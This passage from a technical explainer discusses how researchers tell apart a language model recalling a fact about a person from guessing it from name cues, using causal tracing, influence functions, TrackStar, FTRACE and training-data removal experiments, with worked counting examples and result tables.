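But the formula doesn't show how that information got there. Besides facts about individuals, the 47 relations include seven that Hernandez and colleagues call biases, such as the links from a name to a birthplace, religion or gender. Their formula approximated the model better than the alternative linear methods for these relations too. If "Sweden" can be read from the state at the end of "Astrid Lindgren", the early layers may have retrieved her birthplace, or they may have added a country that fits the name.

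The distinction between biases and facts is also less clear than these categories suggest. Native language counts as a fact in the dataset, but the scores look more like the results of guessing:

| Relation | Questions | GPT-2 XL, correct | GPT-J, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's native language | 919 | 76% | 78% |
| A person's occupation | 821 | 5% | 16% |

GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and got about three times as many occupations right, but it did hardly any better on native languages. One would expect this if both models inferred most of the languages from names or from the solved examples in the prompt, since a larger memory wouldn't help much. Occupations are harder to guess, but they also have more possible wordings, which could account for part of the difference.

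A guess from a name may draw on stored facts about other people. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses this deliberately to predict nationality, by asking a language model to list real, famous people with the same or a similar name and their nationalities. If a model makes a similar association internally, a guess about Hirashima Hideyoshi could involve memories of real people with similar names. This might be why the last subject token mattered somewhat more for heuristics than for generic language modelling. It would also mean that activity in a model's memory isn't enough to show that the model is recalling a fact about the person in the question.

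### A comparison with equally familiar names

The middle-layer peak may not be a general sign of recall. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, but also a strong effect from attention in the earliest layers, probably because the model was combining the parts of the subject's name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early-layer attention contributed more than the MLPs did at the last subject token. A test based on the pattern in GPT-2 XL could therefore misclassify recall in a Qwen-based model as guessing.

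Researchers could separate recall from familiarity in a given model by controlling its training text. They could invent several hundred people with Swedish-sounding names and train the model further on the same number of passages about each. Passages about half of the people would state that they were born in Sweden, while passages about the rest would instead give details of similar length that don't suggest any country. The model would then be about equally familiar with all the names, and the names themselves would suggest Sweden to a similar degree.

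If causal tracing still showed a middle-layer peak only for the people whose birthplace the model had read, the peak would be much better evidence of recall. If the peak also appeared for the people whose birthplace it had not read, it would more likely reflect familiarity with the name.

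## Why a guess has no single source document

If a language model recalls that Jean Marais spoke French, at least one document in its training text gave it that information. If it guesses "French" for Jean Tavernol, an invented person, no such document exists. The model must have learned to associate names like his with French from texts about other people, and each of those texts may have contributed very little.

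### How a model learns a rule about a name

Suppose a model is trained on a biography of someone called Jean who grew up speaking French. This adjusts its parameters to make "French" more probable after the person's full name, and also slightly more probable after "Jean". A biography of another French-speaking Jean strengthens the link between the first name and the language again, but not the link between the first person's full name and the language. After hundreds of such biographies, the first-name link is strong enough to produce an answer about a Jean who wasn't in the training data.

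Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such a rule on purpose. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They then trained small models on 10,000 of these people, with 50 texts about each. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise a program chose it at random. They also trained the models to say "I don't know" about people missing from the training text.

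The higher ρ was, the less often the models responded that they didn't know a person. Instead, they gave confident wrong answers that followed the surname rule, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. These answers can't have come from documents about those people, because there weren't any.

Large language models have learned similar rules from ordinary text. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), they scored up to 0.776 at choosing a person's nationality from 99 options and did better than neural networks that learn from the spelling of names. Some of that score may come from recalling well-known people.

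### General patterns before individual facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the order in which a model learns general patterns and individual facts. Their standard experiment uses 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. For each training text, a program picks a person and writes a new biography from sentence templates in random order. A model with 44 million parameters trains on about two million biographies, or 32 per person.

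The test uses templates that the model has never seen with that person, so memorising sentences doesn't help. It measures the model's loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If a model knows only that there are 100 equally common majors, it gives each one a probability of 1%, and its loss is ln 100 = 4.6. To do better, it has to learn something about individuals. Training went through three phases:

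1. The model very quickly learned which answers each attribute can have and how common they are.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a while. This plateau lasted almost proportionally longer when there were more people.
3. It gradually learned which attributes belong to which person.

During the plateau, the model answers from the wording of the question alone, as in prompt bias. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model may need several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes are specific to that person. It also has to learn to attend to the name. Early in training, its attention was mostly on the words that indicate the attribute, and attention to the name increased during the plateau. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*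 (2024) also found an intermediate "hallucination stage" in a simplified model.

In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the program chose people's attributes independently of their names, so the experiment doesn't show when a model would learn a rule about people called Jean. But such a rule would have an advantage over individual facts, because more examples would support it. The program drew first names from a list of 900, so about 71 of the 64,000 people share each one. If first names had predicted birthplaces, the training data would have contained about 71 times as many examples of each name's rule as of any one person's birthplace. The model would still have had to learn to use names to predict birthplaces.

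### The influence of one document

The most direct way to measure what a document contributed is to train the model again without it and compare the loss on a test question. The difference is the document's leave-one-out influence. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate it without retraining:

loss without z − loss with z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

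- z is the training example to remove, z_test is the test question with its answer, and n is the number of training examples.
- θ̂ stands for the parameters of the trained model, which give the lowest average loss on the training examples.
- L(z, θ̂) is the model's loss on z.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss on z would respond to a small change in each parameter. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
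- H is the Hessian, a matrix of the second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training examples. It measures how firmly the training data hold the parameters in place. Because the formula uses the inverse, H⁻¹, an example has more influence if it pulls the parameters in a direction that the other examples hardly resist.

A positive result means that removing z would make the right answer less probable, so z is a proponent of that answer.

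The formula calculates the effect of giving z slightly less weight, then extrapolates in a straight line to estimate the effect of removing it altogether. It also assumes that training has found the best possible parameters and that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network with only 2,616 parameters, the estimates for the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the real effects.

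### A model that only counts

A model that only counts shows why a single document's influence can be so small. Suppose its training text contains one document about each of 1,000 people called Jean, 800 of whom speak French. When asked about another Jean, the model gives "French" a probability of 800/1,000 = 0.8.

| Documents deleted | Probability of "French" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One about a French speaker | 799/999 = 0.7998 | −0.0002 |
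| One about a speaker of another language | 800/999 = 0.8008 | +0.0008 |
| Ten about French speakers | 790/990 = 0.798 | −0.002 |
| 600 about French speakers | 200/400 = 0.5 | −0.3 |
| All about Jean Tavernol, who isn't among the 1,000 | 800/1,000 = 0.8 | 0 |

Koh and Liang's method gives the same result for a single document. The only parameter is the probability p = 0.8. The loss on a French speaker is −ln p, with gradient −1/p = −1.25. The second derivative is 1/p² = 1.5625 for the French speakers and 1/(1 − p)² = 25 for the others, so the average is H = 0.8 × 1.5625 + 0.2 × 25 = 6.25. Removing one French speaker should therefore change p by about (1/1,000) × (−1.25)/6.25 = −0.0002.

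Suppose a model has learned that an invented person called Jean Etcheverol grew up speaking Basque, and only two training documents state this. A model trained without both documents should go back to guessing "French" from his first name. But removing only one may change nothing, because the other is enough to teach the fact. Leave-one-out influence can therefore be close to zero even when the model recalls the fact.

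### Training with and without an example

Counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much training on an example improves a model's accuracy on it, works better when two documents state the same fact. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it for image classifiers by training them on random subsets of the data. Removing examples one at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs to give reasonably precise results. A random subset leaves out many examples at once, so a few thousand runs are enough to produce estimates for every example.

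One can also measure a document's influence on another text by comparing how accurate the two groups of models are on that text. Zhang and colleagues also did this with their 400 models for each text collection.

In their design, each document has a 25% chance of being in a model's training text. Suppose either document about Etcheverol is enough for a model to answer "Basque". Models trained with the first document always answer correctly, while those trained without it do so only if they have the second, which happens 25% of the time. The first document's influence is therefore 75 percentage points. If ten documents state the fact, each one's influence falls to 0.75⁹, or about 7.5 points.

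For the guess about Jean Tavernol, each model would see about 250 of the 1,000 people called Jean, and adding one French speaker would raise the probability of "French" by about 0.0008. That would be very hard to detect, because each model sees a different set of people, and even if the models only counted, their estimates would typically differ by about 0.02. With about 100 models that saw a given document and 300 that didn't, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.0025 between the two groups, three times the effect of adding one French speaker.

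Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that for most test texts, no single training document had more than a tiny influence. The most influential documents were near-copies of the test text, such as the same news article at a slightly different web address. Texts written from a common template had little influence on each other, because many similar documents shared the effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines the same effect of near-duplicates on memorisation scores.

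A single example can matter when it contains something rare. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images, about 3% of the test set, whose classification depended strongly on particular training images that the model had memorised. For 1,298 of them, it depended strongly on just one training image.

### Where a network departs from counting

In the counting model, someone has to decide that people called Jean form a group. A neural network can also draw on surnames, related names such as Jean-Luc, and any places the question mentions. Texts about people called Pierre may therefore contribute to a guess about Jean Tavernol, which would spread the influence over even more documents. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training text affect answers about people outside it, and what kind of similarity matters.

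A network can also be more confident than the counts justify. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. A model that followed the counts would have given each major a probability of 1%, with a loss of 4.6. But as soon as their model began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on unknown people rose above that of a model with no such knowledge. For example, a model that gives one major a probability of 50% without evidence and divides the rest equally has an average loss of about 5.2. Zucchet and colleagues' model was still less confident about unknown people than about those in its training data.

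Rules and individual facts can also interfere with each other. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a stronger surname rule made the models worse at recalling facts about people who were in the training text. Training the models to say "I don't know" may have contributed. A program that counted surnames and kept a separate list of individuals would not have this problem.

Wang and colleagues considered whether kernel regression could avoid guessing. This method answers a new question by giving more weight to similar training examples. If it counts only almost identical examples as similar, it can memorise the training data and its made-up answers are easy to detect, but it hardly generalises.

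### What a list of ten documents can show

Attribution methods such as Chang and colleagues' TrackStar rank individual training examples, and people usually look at the top of the list. In the counting example, all 800 documents about French speakers have the same influence on the guess about Jean Tavernol, so any ten of them could come first. Those ten would be just over 1% of the documents that support the answer, and deleting them would only lower its probability from 0.8 to 0.798.

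In a real network, the documents would not be exactly tied. Koh and Liang note that their formula gives more influence to examples the model predicts badly, so a list might favour unusual texts. But when hundreds of documents have nearly the same influence, small errors in the estimates can determine which ten appear at the top, making the list a small, partly arbitrary sample of the evidence behind the guess.

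If the training text never mentions Tavernol, even a perfect method can't list an entailing document, one that states or implies his native language. A biography of another Jean could be a correct result, even though it would look irrelevant. If the training text did state his native language but the model failed to learn it, the document that states it might have no more influence than any other document.

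### The influence of a group

Such a guess is most naturally explained by the whole group of texts about French speakers called Jean. Koh and Liang mentioned the effect of a whole subpopulation as an open problem, because their formula assumes that the model changes only a little.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the simplest solution, adding up the estimated influences of the group's members. They used logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Most groups consisted of examples similar in some way, so that removing them would change the model considerably.

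The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the real effects, but they usually underestimated how large the effects were. The counting example shows how this can happen. Adding up 600 influences of −0.0002 gives −0.12, so the predicted probability of "French" is 0.68, but the real one is 0.5. The sum assumes that every deletion has the same effect as the first, but each deletion leaves fewer French speakers to outweigh the 200 others, so the next deletion has a larger effect.

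The two documents about Etcheverol are a more extreme case. If either one is enough for the model to learn the fact, each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. The two influences therefore sum to zero, even though deleting both documents removes the fact.

Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the estimated and real effects had opposite signs, so the high correlations aren't guaranteed. In a language task where each group consisted of examples written by one crowdworker, they found fairly high correlations, 0.77 to 0.86. When they removed all 35,000 examples by the most prolific worker and retrained the model, its overall test performance got worse.

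Later work has tried to correct the estimates by accounting for how members of a group affect each other's influence. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order term to the formula, which made the estimates correlate better with the real effects in linear models. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) still describes the underestimation of group influence as systematic, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) develops another correction.

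Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that adding up influences can also hide opposing effects within a group. In the counting example, the 800 French speakers contribute −0.16 in total and the 200 others +0.16, so the predicted effect of deleting all 1,000 documents is zero, although the model would have no information left about people called Jean. Choi and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger when the effects of a group's members varied more.

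Koh and colleagues left open whether their results apply to neural networks, and much of the evidence on group estimates comes from simpler models. For a language model, it would be reasonable to use such estimates to choose which groups to investigate, then retrain without the most promising ones to measure their effect.

### Why well-known facts also have thin influences

If a model recalls Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from thousands of documents, each one has as little influence on the answer as any single document has on a guess. The lack of one influential document therefore doesn't show that the model is guessing.

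A guess can also depend on very few documents, so concentrated influence doesn't prove recall. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on about 20,000 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. They removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The classifier then made wrong predictions about many other children. For one of these errors, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient, but the prediction was still a guess based on other people. A language model could similarly guess something about a person from a rare name that only four people in its training data share.

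What distinguishes recall from a guess is who the influential documents are about:

| | Few influential documents | Many influential documents |
|---|---|---|
| About the person in the question (recall) | Jean Etcheverol's native language | Astrid Lindgren's birthplace |
| About other people (guess) | A guess from a rare first name | A guess from the name Jean |

This suggests comparing the effects of deleting two groups of documents. For the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian, one group would contain every text about him and the other texts about people with similar surnames. If a model answers "French" because it recalls the fact, deleting the first group should make that answer less likely, while deleting the second shouldn't and might make the answer more likely by weakening the association with Italian.

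A document can belong to either row of the table, depending on the question. A biography of Jean Marais can support recall when someone asks about Marais, but only a guess when someone asks about Jean Tavernol.

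## What tracing experiments find behind guessed answers

Deleting groups of documents and retraining the model takes far too much computation to do for thousands of answers. Researchers have instead estimated which passages influenced an answer, searched the training text for the fact, or removed selected facts from part of that text.

### A benchmark that expects a source

Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark called FTRACE to test how well attribution methods trace facts to training examples. They further trained mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google, on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences, so that they would know which examples had taught it each fact. They then tested the methods on questions from LAMA that the model had got wrong before this training and right afterwards. A method did well if it ranked the sentences that express the fact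 near the top of its list.

This standard assumes that the model learned each answer from a sentence stating it. If mT5 instead guesses "French" from the name Jean, it learned to do so from sentences about other people, and FTRACE would count all of those sentences as wrong.

FTRACE can also make the opposite mistake, counting passages as correct when the model learned nothing from them. BM25, a standard search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. This ranking doesn't depend on the model, so BM25 would return the same passages, and FTRACE would count them as correct, whatever the model had learned.

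The benchmark scores each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank for the first correct passage. If that passage comes first for one question and fourth for another, the score is (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.625. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | What it compares | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| TracIn | Gradients | 0.624 | 1.000 |
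| Embeddings | Hidden states | 0.643 | 0.996 |

The invented facts link numbered entities at random, as in "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII". mT5 got none of them right before the extra training and 81% right afterwards. It must have stored the facts, since names and common answers couldn't help it guess. TracIn ranked a true source first every time.

Guessing isn't the only possible explanation for the lower scores on real facts. mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the real facts before the extra training, which would leave little change for a gradient method to detect. The ranking was also easier than it looks, because each method ranked only the true sources and about 300 other examples to save computation. Akyürek and colleagues chose 100 of these other examples to have the same answer as the question, because they had noticed that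 attribution methods tend to pick such examples. That tendency is a flaw if the model recalled the fact, but it may be correct if the model guessed.

### How TrackStar ranks passages

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues developed, can rank all the text a model was trained on. It starts from the same idea as Koh and Liang's formula: a passage influences an answer if learning from the passage changes the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. For each passage, and for each question with its answer, it computes a list of numbers in five steps:

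1. **Gradient.** Calculate the gradient of the loss. For a passage, the loss covers all its tokens. For a question, it covers only the answer.
2. **Optimizer correction.** Divide each number by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, which the training program has already estimated. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate the comparison.
3. **Projection.** Compress the billions of numbers to 65,536 by combining them with random weights. Even so, the index for the whole training text takes up 87 terabytes.
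4. **Hessian approximation.** Shrink the directions in which gradients are commonly large, using a matrix R that stands in for the Hessian.
5. **Normalisation.** Scale the list to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

In symbols, with P for the projection and V for the average squared gradient of each parameter, steps 1 to 4 give

G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (∇L(z) / √V).

The influence score is the product of the two normalised lists:

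score = (G(passage) / ‖G(passage)‖) · (G(question) / ‖G(question)‖).

Lists of two numbers, instead of 65,536, are enough to show what normalisation does. In this example, the question's list is (1, 0), a short biography's is (0.8, 0.6), and a long, repetitive web page's is (2, 10). Without normalisation, the web page scores higher than the biography, 2 to 0.8. With normalisation, the web page scores only 2/√104 = 0.20, while the biography still scores 0.8.

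The matrix R in step 4 is a mixture:

R = λ × R_eval + (1 − λ) × R_train.

R_train comes from the gradients of training passages and R_eval from those of the test questions. Chang and colleagues added R_eval because the top passages otherwise tended to resemble the question in wording. They chose λ (0.99 for the main test) so that the mixture shrinks roughly the 1,000 most common directions in the questions' gradients.

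This makes TrackStar's lists more specific to each fact, but it probably also makes them understate prompt bias. If a model answers "Paris" mainly because the question ends in "was born in the city of:", the passages it learned this from will share the directions that step 4 shrinks. The lists should understate the effect of name cues less, since the names differ from question to question.

### Stating the fact and raising its probability

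Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4, a collection of English web text split into 365 million passages. They used 5,415 facts, with rare and common facts about equally represented, and limited how often any one answer could occur. A separate model judged whether a passage entailed the fact. A manual check found that 13% of the passages it had accepted did not entail the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did.

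The researchers also measured influence more directly by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each question.

| Method, searching all of C4 | Mean reciprocal rank | Entailing passage in top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
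| Gecko (compares meanings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar without R or normalisation | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much as training on BM25's.

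In a second test, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and the ones that stated each fact were already known. One training step on a sentence that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52% on average, compared with 0.90% for a sentence chosen by TrackStar. TrackStar's sentences still raised it more when Chang and colleagues reworded the questions. So the sentences that most raise an answer's probability often don't state the answer.

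The extra training step is a reasonable test of influence, but it favours methods like TrackStar. In ordinary gradient descent with step size η, one step on a passage changes the loss on a question by approximately

−η × ∇L(question) · ∇L(passage).

This is an uncorrected version of what TrackStar computes, so a method that compares gradients starts with an advantage over one that compares words. The advantage isn't guaranteed, since the version without R or normalisation did worst of all. A more basic limitation is that the step measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what the passage contributed when the model first learned the answer.

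Searching all the text was also much harder than earlier tests had suggested. TRAK, an older gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it about 300 distractors per question, but only 0.001 when it had to search all the Wikipedia sentences.

### Passages about other people

The clearest signs of guessing come from reading the passages. For each of these questions, TrackStar looked for passages supporting the correct answer.

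| Question and answer | TrackStar's first passage |
|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in: Addis Ababa | Biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia |
| Lars Johansson speaks: Swedish | Family record of Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 |
| Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in: Paris | Article about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned a film into animated images |
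| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | Article stating that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language: Dutch | Record of his own birth in Amsterdam |
| Cadillac was formed in: Detroit | Announcement of a podcast about comics |

The 8-billion-parameter model answered "Addis Ababa" for Shumye. The second passage on his list was a web comment praising a song, under a title that contains "Addis Ababa" and the name of the singer Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage mentions Shumye, but together they link his first name to Ethiopia and its capital, as one would expect if the model had guessed from the name.

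Van Scheltema's case is different because the passage is about him. It doesn't state his native language, but it says he was born in Amsterdam, and someone born there probably speaks Dutch. If the model used the passage, it inferred his native language from his birthplace rather than recalling it exactly or guessing it from his name.

Some of these examples are hand-picked, but those for Johansson, Forest and Disneyland come from a random sample of ten. In the same sample, the top passages for the television cook Rachael Ray and the singer Michel Sardou were about the right person.

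Chang and colleagues also sorted the top ten passages for each question by type. For facts whose subject and answer appear together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the passages entailed the fact, and another 40% shared at least one significant word with the subject or the answer. These partial matches were more common for rarer facts. They suggest that the model may rely on associations, such as between names and nationalities, when it hasn't learned about the person.

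That is plausible, but part of the trend is arithmetic. If only three passages in the training text state a fact, they can fill at most three of the top ten places, even when the model recalls the fact perfectly. Other passages must fill the rest, and those with a similar name are obvious candidates. It would be more informative to know how often the model ranks a passage about another person above an available passage that states the fact.

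Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that a passage mentioning "Addis Ababa" may raise that answer's probability in general. But the 62% figure can't be used to estimate how often the model guesses, because a passage that states where someone died will normally contain the answer too.

Wrong answers are more revealing, because the model can't have recalled a true fact. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and Chang and colleagues traced the answers it gave instead. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these supported answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset had "comedian", and placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the dataset had Australia.

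Only 7.1% of the passages behind the wrong answers were entailing, while a much larger share were partial matches. Chang and colleagues conclude that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from partial information. This is good evidence for guessing, but the set of errors included ambiguous questions and replies that didn't fit the format. Chang and colleagues removed these when preparing the set for publication, which left only 966 errors.

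### Noise and saturated gradients

A passage that doesn't state the fact may also reach the top of the list for reasons unrelated to guessing. The podcast for Cadillac seems to be noise. Chang and colleagues found that gradient methods sometimes pick long or repetitive passages, perhaps because a weak similarity adds up over many tokens. For example, one passage listed for the answer "English" repeats that an entry is "only available in English and All Languages".

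Saturation is another possible cause. Once a model gives an answer a probability close to 1, its loss on that answer and the gradient are both close to zero. The passages that taught it the fact may then look unimportant, although the model would not know the fact without them. The model may have learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so saturation could explain why the top passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin was about an orchestra from Amsterdam.

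Saturation should mostly affect common facts, and guessing rare ones. Chang and colleagues found signs of both. Entailing passages became less frequent for facts with more than 10,000 joint mentions, which saturation and faulty questions (such as which country "City" is in) explain better than guessing does. Saturation is a poor explanation for the case of Alemayehu Shumye, unless the model had somehow learned a great deal about an obscure person.

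Comparing questions the model got right with those it got wrong shows how hard it is to identify recall from these lists. For both, TrackStar searched the Wikipedia sentences for sources of the correct answer.

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entailing sentence in the top ten | 48.9% | 51.5% |
| Change in probability, true sources | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| Change in probability, TrackStar's choices | +0.69% | +1.42% |

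An entailing sentence appeared near the top slightly less often when the model knew the answer, whereas it should appear there more often if it were a reliable sign of recall. The changes in probability fit the saturation account, since a true source had over three times as much effect when the model didn't already give the right answer. In those cases, TrackStar's choices still had 1.3 times the effect of the true sources, compared with 2.2 times when the model was right. Saturation therefore seems to explain only part of the difference between influence and entailment.

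Neither FTRACE nor the TrackStar study separated recalled right answers from guessed ones before tracing them. Testing invented names would make this separation possible. If TrackStar listed similar passages for Alemayehu Shumye and for an invented person named Alemayehu, it would be much easier to interpret the passages about other people as the basis of a guess.

### Larger models rely more on entailing passages

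Chang and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters, and at several points during training. TrackStar ranked entailing sentences higher for larger models and for models trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models depend more on passages that state the facts.

This trend fits the expectation that larger models guess less often. It could also arise because better models produce cleaner gradients, which make it easier for TrackStar to find a source. The projection is unlikely to have caused the trend, because only the largest model would clearly have gained from keeping more than 65,536 numbers.

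The range of models is narrow by current standards. The influence of entailing passages may have continued to grow in later models, but three sizes are too few to show by how much.

### Right answers without a source

Another way to find possible guesses is to look for facts that a model gets right but that are missing from its training text. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They asked it translated LAMA questions in 53 languages. It got 19.1% right in English, 12.1% in Afrikaans and 4.9% in Albanian.

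For each correct answer, they searched the Wikipedia of that language, as it stood shortly before mBERT's release, for a passage that contained both subject and object. If there was none, they counted the fact as absent. Some correct answers had no source by this test, including a number in Afrikaans and Albanian. Zhao and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

- **Shared words**, where subject and object have a word or part of a word in common, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega".
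- **Naming cues**, which covers all questions about native language, language used, citizenship, religion and the country where a place is. One example is the native language of the actress Go Hyeon-jeong, which is Korean.
- **Others**, such as the fact that the programme *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC.

Many of the absent facts fell into the first two groups, which Zhao and colleagues consider easy to predict without knowing the fact. They consider the third group likely cases of transfer, in which the model learned the fact in one language and used it in another. They conclude that only a fraction of the absent facts came from transfer.

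The sorting rules could misclassify answers in both directions. They don't count birthplace as a naming-cue relation, so the third group includes the correct answers that Aleksandar Novaković was born in Belgrade and Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain in Paris. Both look like guesses from the name. The rules also count every correct answer about a native language as a naming cue if it shares no words with the subject. One such answer, in Albanian, was that Andrew Jackson spoke English. mBERT was trained on the English Wikipedia, so it could well have stored facts about an American president.

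The search also misses some sources. It found no passage in the Afrikaans Wikipedia that mentions both the United Kingdom and London, which is hard to believe. It left out lists and tables, and searching for exact names overlooks other spellings and pronouns. A fact that seems absent from one language may therefore have a source in that language, a source in another, or no source.

### Removing facts from the training text

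Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, had more control because they removed facts from the training data. They took an English model of 572 million parameters and trained it further on Persian web text, mixed with some English so that it would retain what it had learned. Before this training, they removed sentences about the subjects of 500 facts from the Persian text to test whether the model could still answer in Persian using what it had learned in English.

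For each question, the model chose between the right answer and four wrong ones. In the hard version, the wrong answers resembled the right one, so the options for an Iranian's birthplace, for example, were all Iranian cities. In the easy version, the wrong answers were picked at random from answers to the same kind of question, so the model could often use a Persian name to pick the only Iranian city. Choosing at random would score 20% in both versions.

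| Persian training text | Hard options | Random options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The last row shows that removing text did not in itself reduce the model's accuracy. Removing only the sentences that contain both subject and answer left much of the model's accuracy intact. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences, for example when one sentence names a person and the next gives "his" birthplace. Researchers who delete only the sentences stating a fact could therefore mistake this kind of learning for a guess.

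When no sentence in the Persian text mentioned the subject, the model still chose the right answer 32.4% of the time with hard answer options and 42.4% with random ones. Oji and colleagues attribute the difference to shallow cues such as names. They interpret above-baseline accuracy on the hard version as evidence of limited transfer from English.

Getting the same answer after the removal doesn't by itself prove that the model guessed, because the English text still contained the facts. Some of these answers seem to have come from that text, since accuracy varied with how often the subject appeared in it. Among facts the model knew in English, it got 46% to 51% right on the hard version when the subject appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, but did little better than the baseline when the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times.

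Guessing is easiest to see in facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. Their subjects have a median of only 284 mentions in English, compared with 196,000 for the other subjects. The next table covers only facts that the model got right in English.

| Model and type of fact | Hard options | Random options |
|---|---|---|
| All Persian mentions removed, Persian-related | 25.0% | 55.2% |
| All Persian mentions removed, general | 41.5% | 48.7% |
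| No Persian training, Persian-related | 29.2% | 44.2% |
| No Persian training, general | 27.4% | 31.8% |

The model did better on Persian-related facts than on general ones when the options were random, but much worse, and close to chance, when the options were hard. It apparently linked a Persian name to Iranian cities in general, but not to the correct one.

The 25.0% is based on only about 24 facts, the 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts that the model got right in English on the hard version. It got six of these right in Persian. Names may not explain the whole 30-point gain in the first row, because the model without Persian training also gained 15 points from random options.

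Limiting the comparison to facts the model gets right in English doesn't exclude guesses either. If a name suggests the right answer in English, it may do the same in Persian, and the fact will seem to have transferred. Hard options, such as several Iranian cities, reduce this problem because a cue that points to Iran doesn't help to choose between them. To find out whether the remaining correct answers are guesses, researchers would have to remove the subjects from both the English and the Persian text.

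### Searching for the same words

People can search some models' training text themselves. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, covers all 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with public training data. It looks for word sequences in the model's response that also occur in those documents:

1. Find the longest sequences that occur word for word in the training text, without crossing a sentence boundary.
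2. Keep those made up of the least common words. The number kept is 5% of the response's length in tokens, rounded up.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each sequence.
4. Merge overlapping sequences, and combine extracts from the same document.
5. Use BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the question and response.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to trace an average response. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found documents with the same words, and users could check where those documents came from.

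A match can show that the model had access to the statement during training, but not that the model learned the answer from it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading the matching documents as causes of the response, or even as evidence for it.

Finding no match is also weak evidence that the model guessed. The training text may state the same fact in other words, and a short answer gets very few searches. For a 12-token response, OLMoTrace keeps only one sequence.

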